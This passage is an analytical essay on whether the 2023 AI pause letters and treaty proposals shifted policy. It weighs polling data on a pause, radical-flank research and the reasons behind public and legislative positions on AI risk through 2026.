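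The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a state might publish one just to get its rival to slow down. But it makes it harder for senators to oppose a pause on the ground that Beijing does not take the danger seriously. The two governments had also agreed, during Xi's September visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Inspections would go much further than a hotline, and would be the real test of whether either side would accept limits on its own training runs.

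## Did the letters and treaty proposals cause the change?

The usual account of 2023 is that the letters and treaty drafts widened the range of policies politicians would consider, and that this is why politicians now argue about p(doom). There is good evidence that politicians in 2026 propose measures they would not have proposed in 2022. It is much harder to show that the letters were the cause, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only two weeks before the pause letter came out, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Most of the reasons people give for their positions also have little to do with the probability of a catastrophe.

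### Politicians moved more than the public

When Bernie Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked for something similar three and a half years earlier, and White House reporters had laughed. Ambitious politicians were still wary. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) quoted the progressive pollster Adam Carlson, who thought Democrats were making "a big strategic error" by leaving the issue to others.

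Within days of the pause letter, the forum thread *Widening Overton Window* listed signs that a wider range of views was becoming acceptable in public debate, including articles in major newspapers, remarks by several members of Congress and the question at the White House. But these examples were chosen by people who wanted that change. A weekly count of how often legislators and newspapers mentioned extinction or a pause, starting in 2022, would be better evidence of when the debate widened and by how much.

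Public opinion is easier to measure, and many Americans supported drastic limits on AI before the letters. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2021, 57.7% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI (AI that can feel). Support was higher in 2023, but either ChatGPT or the letters could explain the increase.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% said yes. Because the question gave only one side, YouGov asked another 1,000 people a few days later, randomly assigning each to one of three wordings. Support was 61% with the original wording, 60% when the question also quoted critics of the letter, and 57% with no arguments. With about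 330 people per wording, the differences between wordings could be due to chance. The fall from 69% to 61% on the original wording is larger, perhaps because YouGov had changed the preceding questions.

Later polls covered stronger measures. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the pause applied to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks and would last "until stronger regulations are in place". In the survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between pairs of policies. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal.

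| Poll | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, citing the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | A third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause until stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
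| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The two rows from June 2026 describe the same ban, which would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Most voters preferred it to doing nothing, but only a fifth preferred it to mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards. People asked only about a pause cannot say that they would prefer something milder, so the polls show that most Americans find a pause acceptable, but not whether it is what they want most. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) had similarly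 concluded from 28 surveys that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

Some of the pollsters want stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute has a sister organisation that lobbies, and its *New Polling* says the institute exists partly to warn people about "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute (2025) ran a survey in which just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. AI Impacts warned that Data for Progress might also have an agenda. But these pollsters' figures are close to YouGov's, so their sympathies are unlikely to explain the majorities.

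The way people answer surveys may explain part of these poll results. In the 2023 survey on sentient AI, 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", but only 49% said that AI was developing too fast. At least 22% of the sample therefore supported slowing AI development without saying it was too fast. Some of them were probably agreeing because the statement sounded reasonable. The same habit may have inflated a June 2026 result, in which 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it.

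There is less evidence about a treaty. According to Miotti, 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI in a 2023 YouGov poll paid for by Control AI, a British campaign group. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 55% of American voters supported coordinating safety standards with allies, which made it one of the less popular safety measures tested. Neither question mentioned foreign inspectors or a compute cap, which are the demanding parts of the treaty drafts.

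### Letters, new models and the incidents of 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the pause letter, the extinction statement, the summits and the polls as signs of one trend, in which uncontrolled AI looks increasingly harmful and countries have more room to cooperate. It cautions that rising concern may change what people talk about without changing policy. The letters may have caused the events that followed them, but all of these events came after ChatGPT, so better AI may have caused them all, including the letters.

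The pause letter was a reaction to new models, and its main demand named GPT-4. Without the letter, the same models would still have alarmed Geoffrey Hinton and given politicians something to ask about. The letter added a specific proposal, with a set length and a threshold for which models it covered. YouGov could ask about a six-month pause in April 2023 only because the letter had just proposed one. Senator Hawley asked the witnesses at Sam Altman's hearing about the proposal, Chuck Schumer brought it up at his forum, legislative staff in California quoted it in 2024, and Sanders's office was still citing it in 2026.

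A citation does not show that the letter changed anyone's mind, because politicians often quote a document that supports a position they already hold. Sanders may be an example. In an earlier television interview, he had called for a pause mainly because of unemployment, asking what people would do "when people have no jobs" (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*).

The treaty drafts had even less visible influence on governments. The idea of an inspection agency reached Rishi Sunak and António Guterres after Altman had promoted it and before most of the drafts existed. The UN's advisory body later declined to recommend an agency with strong powers. In 2023 the United States used a compute threshold to decide which companies had to report their training, not to cap training.

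Company lobbying is a good explanation of why officials took up the agency proposal so quickly, because Altman had access to senators and heads of government that no campaigner had. But it doesn't explain well how a ban on superintelligence reached Congress, since none of the leading companies' chief executives had asked for one. Companies also worked to reduce the policy options, most obviously when OpenAI opposed California's bill and Microsoft and Meta supported a ban on state AI laws.

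Local anger about data centres gave politicians another reason to talk about a moratorium. Axios cited a 2026 Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Candidates of both parties responded, and Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year halt to new data centres. A politician who starts from that position can come to support a wider pause on AI without considering the risk of extinction.

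The incidents of 2026 clearly affected Congress, where the kill switch bill appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure and Sanders used the break-in to argue for his own bill. They had no obvious effect on how many Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. In late September, after the break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64%, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by the journalists Ortutay and Sanders (2026). The two polls offered different answer options, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost nobody in the later poll did. Excluding undecided respondents, the share that chose "too quickly" was 75% in February, higher than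 in September.

The larger change came earlier, between 2023, when 49% said AI was developing too fast, and February 2026. That rise came too late to be an immediate effect of the letters, and the break-in happened after it. People had spent those years using AI, reading about layoffs and, in some places, living near data centres. General concern about AI did not rise. In August 2023, 62% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, compared with 56% in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey.

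Opinion could still change suddenly after something worse. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, one participant compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but until it happened they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans. Another participant worried that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters.

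It was probably new models and, later, real incidents that made politicians willing to listen, and the pause letter that determined one of the first things they heard. The two weeks in March 2023 between the release of GPT-4 and the letter offer a small test. If newspapers and legislators had begun to mention pausing AI by then, the letter was probably not necessary. If they began only after the letter, it probably introduced the idea sooner, though somebody else might have proposed a pause later that spring.

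### Whether extreme demands help moderate ones

The letters could also have mattered indirectly, by making milder policies look reasonable. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A group can be radical in its tactics, its demands or its refusal to compromise. Researchers disagree about whether such groups usually help or harm the movement's moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about campaigns for animal rights or against climate change. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the other group was radical for only some participants. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed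 less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

That last result matters most for AI. The people who wrote the letters and treaty drafts made radical demands but used ordinary methods, such as signatures, newspaper articles and testimony. If the result carries over, Yudkowsky's article did not make the pause letter more attractive just by asking for more. Other experiments have also focused on conduct. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about protests over a British university's catering and over fracking in the United States, and in one version the protest was completely nonviolent.

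The experiments measure how the public reacts just after reading about unfamiliar activists. Legislators hear from the same groups for years, and they care about whether a group can deliver votes or expertise. A direct test for AI would be simple. Half of a sample could choose between no regulation and mandatory standards, and the other half could also choose a worldwide ban. If more people in the second half rejected having no regulation, the ban would have helped the case for standards. The AI Policy Institute always offered two options at a time, so its survey didn't test this.

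Moderates seem to have used the comparison themselves. California's legislative staff stressed that the state's bill stopped well short of licensing or a compute cap. In an autumn 2023 forum post, Leahy and Gabe complained that Dario Amodei had presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Amodei was defending responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach certain abilities. The organisation that designed these policies described them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

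Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, did not regard this as a success for radicals. He and his co-author, Gabe, argue that many people who worry about AI privately want to stop progress towards human-level AI but publicly support only what seems feasible. They call this lying, because it predictably leaves others with a false belief. It also makes it harder to ask for a halt, since politicians reply that most experts on AI safety disagree. Leahy and Gabe tell those who hold back that "YOU ARE the Overton window". They want leading organisations to say openly that AI progress should stop and that there is otherwise "more than a 10% chance" that everyone dies.

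Several readers objected. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they do not hide the higher figure. Another, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement had succeeded by refusing to compromise, and wanted more evidence before everyone adopted one tactic. A third asked whether most people at the organisations concerned really believed the statement. If they did not, Leahy and Gabe were treating people who disagreed with it as if they secretly believed it.

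One reader who did not share Leahy's pessimism still thought that a company head whose p(doom) was 10% should tell a legislature so when asked. This demand is narrower than asking everyone to campaign for a halt, and easier to defend. A senator can weigh a witness's honest estimate against other evidence only if the witness discloses it.

Both sides could cite the events of September 2026. Coxon's blunt warning drew public agreement from quieter colleagues and calls for action in Congress, much as Leahy and Gabe would have predicted. But a senior Democrat told Axios that such extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility, which was the reaction Leahy and Gabe's opponents feared. Candour seems to have worked better for Coxon than for Yudkowsky in 2023, and by the time Coxon spoke, the break-in had made the warning easier to believe.

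### What explains people's positions

Fear of extinction does not explain all of the support for a pause. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 57% of respondents supported a pause when the question contained no arguments, but only 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. At least one respondent in ten therefore wanted a pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction, as did many signatories of the letter.

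Opponents often have other reasons too. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of objectors, was that other problems such as climate change mattered more. Only 23.4% of objectors, or about 6% of the public, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. These reasons can overlap, because a person may put climate change first because they think extinction from AI is unlikely.

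Perceived risk does predict support for AI regulation when researchers compare it with other influences. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined support for slowing AI and for stronger measures, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human systems. Support for both was higher among people who saw AI as riskier and among people who trusted the government, and lower among people who trusted AI companies. But a general sense that AI is risky is not a p(doom) estimate, and answers collected at one time cannot show whether fear leads people to want regulation or the other way round.

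Democrats and Republicans have similar views about the danger of AI. In the August 2023 poll that The Hill reported, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of humanity. In June 2026, the two parties were only one point apart on whether companies should hold back smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. One participant in the forum thread of spring 2023 had predicted "tribal warfare" between people who wanted to slow AI and people who wanted to speed it up. Among voters, this had only partly happened by September 2026. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans, but 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal when Data for Progress described it to them. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would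 handle AI better.

People can want strict AI rules because they worry about jobs or distrust companies, even if their p(doom) is zero. Jobs seem to matter to more people than extinction does. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor, and about as many want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

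Competition with China seems to influence officials much more than voters. President Trump gave it as a reason not to slow down, but slightly less than half of Americans considered it highly important for AI policy, though Republicans were more likely to. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), which surveyed 1,741 voters in February, found that they preferred safety rules even if America might lose its lead. Politicians can usually ignore such preferences because few people vote on them. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, only about 1% of Americans named advances in computers and technology in the autumn of 2026.

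The case that p(doom) affects policy disagreements is strongest among specialists. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that researchers focused on present harms and those focused on future catastrophes differ partly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. They say this difference partly explains disputes about which regulations are proportionate. They also point to different values, such as whether to put the most disadvantaged people or future generations first, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the risk.

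When politicians cite a probability, it tends to be low. In September 2026, William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause because "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon attack, AI-supported dictatorship or an economy-wrecking hack was too great. That figure is below the roughly 10% at which high-end estimates begin, and it covers several dangers besides extinction. Lawrence was arguing for a low threshold for action, so an opponent could accept the 5% figure and still disagree with him.

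Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by describing the same pause to people while randomly varying the stated risk of catastrophe, the number of jobs at stake and whether China takes part. If p(doom) drives opinion, support should rise steeply as the stated risk goes from 1% to 50%. Surveying legislators is harder because they have reasons to hide what they think, but their reactions to events may reveal some of it. A verified agreement with China, for example, would raise r, the share of the risk that a pause removes, without changing p. Legislators who had really objected because of China should then drop their opposition, and any who still opposed a pause would need another reason.
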